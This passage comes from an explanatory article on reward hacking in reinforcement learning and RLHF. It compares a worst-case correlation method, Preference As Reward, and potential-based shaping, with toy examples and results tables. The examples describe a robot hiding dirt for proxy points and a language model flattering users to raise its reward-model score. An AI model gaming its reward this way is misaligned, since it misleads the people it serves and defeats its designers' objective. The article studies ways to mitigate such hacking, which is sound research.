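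For a small example, replace the corridor with a single choice between removing dirt, hiding it and doing nothing. The proxy gives 8, 10 and 0 points, and the true worth is 8, 0 and 0. The reference policy removes the dirt half the time, hides it 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The correlation is then about 0.73. The table converts the worst case back into points, using the true reward's mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which are both 4:

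| Policy | Proxy return | Worst-case return | Actual worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Always hide | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always remove | 8 | 4.24 | 8 |
| Remove 80% of the time, hide 20% | 8.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The last policy has the highest worst-case return. The method therefore rejects the policy that is optimal under the proxy, but the policy it selects still hides some dirt, because a correlation of 0.73 cannot rule out that hiding is valuable. Determining whether it is would take information about hiding itself, such as one human comparison.

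The researchers tested the method on the same four kinds of task and on training a language model with a small reward model as the proxy. Their main rival was the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which subtracts a fixed multiple of √χ² from the proxy return. The true returns were:

| Task | Reference policy | Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
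| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method improved on the reference policy in all five tasks. The other method outperformed it in three tasks but did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic task.

The guarantee was much weaker than these results. In rescaled units, the reference policy's worst-case return is zero because both terms of the formula are zero. The worst-case returns of the trained policies were all negative, from −0.10 for the language model to −268 for traffic. The formula therefore did not guarantee improvement in any task, and training apparently did not find the policies that the theory requires. The true returns rose because the true rewards were less adverse than the worst case.

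The method's performance also depends heavily on r. In the tomato world, it reached a true return of 8.24 with r at 0.4, but only 0.13 with r at 0.1 and 0.16 with r at 0.7, far below the reference policy's 5.96. The paper suggests estimating r from the true reward for a sample of states and actions. This is again information about the intended objective, and the shaping formula has no term for it.

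### Another meaning of "shaping"

The title of a paper by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, seems to contradict the argument so far. However, the paper uses "shaping" for any transformation of a reward model's score before training. Its method, Preference As Reward, replaces the score R of a response by

1 ÷ (1 + exp(R_ref − R)),

where R_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference one. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal and levels off at 1.

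The transformation changes the rewards of different responses by different amounts, and these changes do not cancel over a response, so it is not potential-based. In the flattery example, the accurate answer scores 1 and the flattering one 3. If the reference response also scores 1, the transformed rewards are 0.50 and 0.88. Under the same KL penalty, the optimal policy now flatters 14% of the time instead of 45%. A third answer scoring 6 would get 0.99, so pursuing it would add little reward.

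The method cannot detect that the answer scoring 3 is flattery, so an excellent honest answer with the same score would lose just as much of its advantage. It adds a general assumption that very high scores are less trustworthy than moderate ones. Fu and colleagues base this assumption on experiments comparing the reward model's scores with the judgements of another model, DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary training kept raising the scores while the share of responses that DeepSeek-V3 rated above the starting model's fell. Capping the scores or strengthening the KL penalty reduced the damage.

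At the end of training with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Preference As Reward had the highest win rate of the methods compared, and it beat the others by at least five percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0. It still performed well when training ran twice as long. Yet the paper describes reward hacking as "ultimately unavoidable" if training goes on long enough, and presents the benefit as a longer period in which developers can safely stop. The formula suggests this is because a higher score always gives a higher transformed reward, so without a KL penalty the best response to each prompt is still the one the reward model scores highest.

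These results are useful evidence about transforming scores, but not about policy invariance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses "shaping" in a similar way. It measures biases in five reward models, such as biases towards long or overconfident answers, and uses a method called "mechanistic reward shaping" to reduce some of them after the models have been trained. This method changes the base reward itself, and it requires a small amount of labelled data and a decision about which preferences count as biases.

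### When a correction does harm

A term that can repair the optimal policy can also damage it. Suppose the corridor's designer is wrong about the right-hand end, which does hold the bin, so reaching it is worth 10 points. The penalty of 3 then leads the robot to a return of 6.48 instead of 8.10, and further training will not help. A potential based on the same mistake would at worst slow the robot's learning.

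Whether the designer should add the penalty depends on the probability p that the right-hand end is a hiding place worth nothing. With the penalty, the robot earns 6.48 either way. Without it, the robot goes right and earns 8.10 × (1 − p) on average. The penalty is therefore worth adding only if p is above 20%.

A designer who trusts the base reward has good reason to keep any extra reward in potential-based form, since no other form preserves the optimal policy in every environment. This applies to the bicycle example, where the base reward for reaching the goal was sound. It applies less well to a reward model, which almost certainly has some exploitable error, so the designer has to judge whether a given correction would remove more errors than it adds.

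### Shaping a corrected reward

A designer can use both kinds of term, because the invariance theorem holds for any base reward, including a corrected one. If the corrected reward is R + g, training on R + g + F preserves the policies that are optimal for R + g. In the corridor, suppose the designer combines the penalty of 3 with the original potential, which favours the dirt. Walking left still returns 2.48, but walking right now returns only 1.67. The potential still guides the robot towards the dirt early in training, and going there is now optimal under the corrected base reward.

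The correction and the shaping term can be added in either order without changing the sum, but the designer should choose the correction before computing the potential. A potential computed from the old proxy's values will still reward moves towards the hiding place. The penalty applies only to the last move, so a greedy learner would still hide the dirt in its first episode with a probability of 84%. It would eventually learn not to, but recalculating the potential from the corrected reward avoids the delay.

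Each kind of correction also limits where shaping can be used. Reward repair trains a new policy in every round, so shaping could help by speeding up learning, and it does not affect comparisons of whole episodes with the same start. In the insulin task, though, the researchers split each episode into three parts and compared the parts. Potentials do not cancel over part of an episode, so the designer would have to leave F out of the returns when fitting g. The worst-case method also needs the unshaped proxy, because shaping changes the correlation r. For a language model, the developer should first transform the score of the finished response and then spread the result over the tokens as changes in potential. Transforming each token's reward separately would break the cancellation, and the total would then depend on the intermediate scores as well as the final one.
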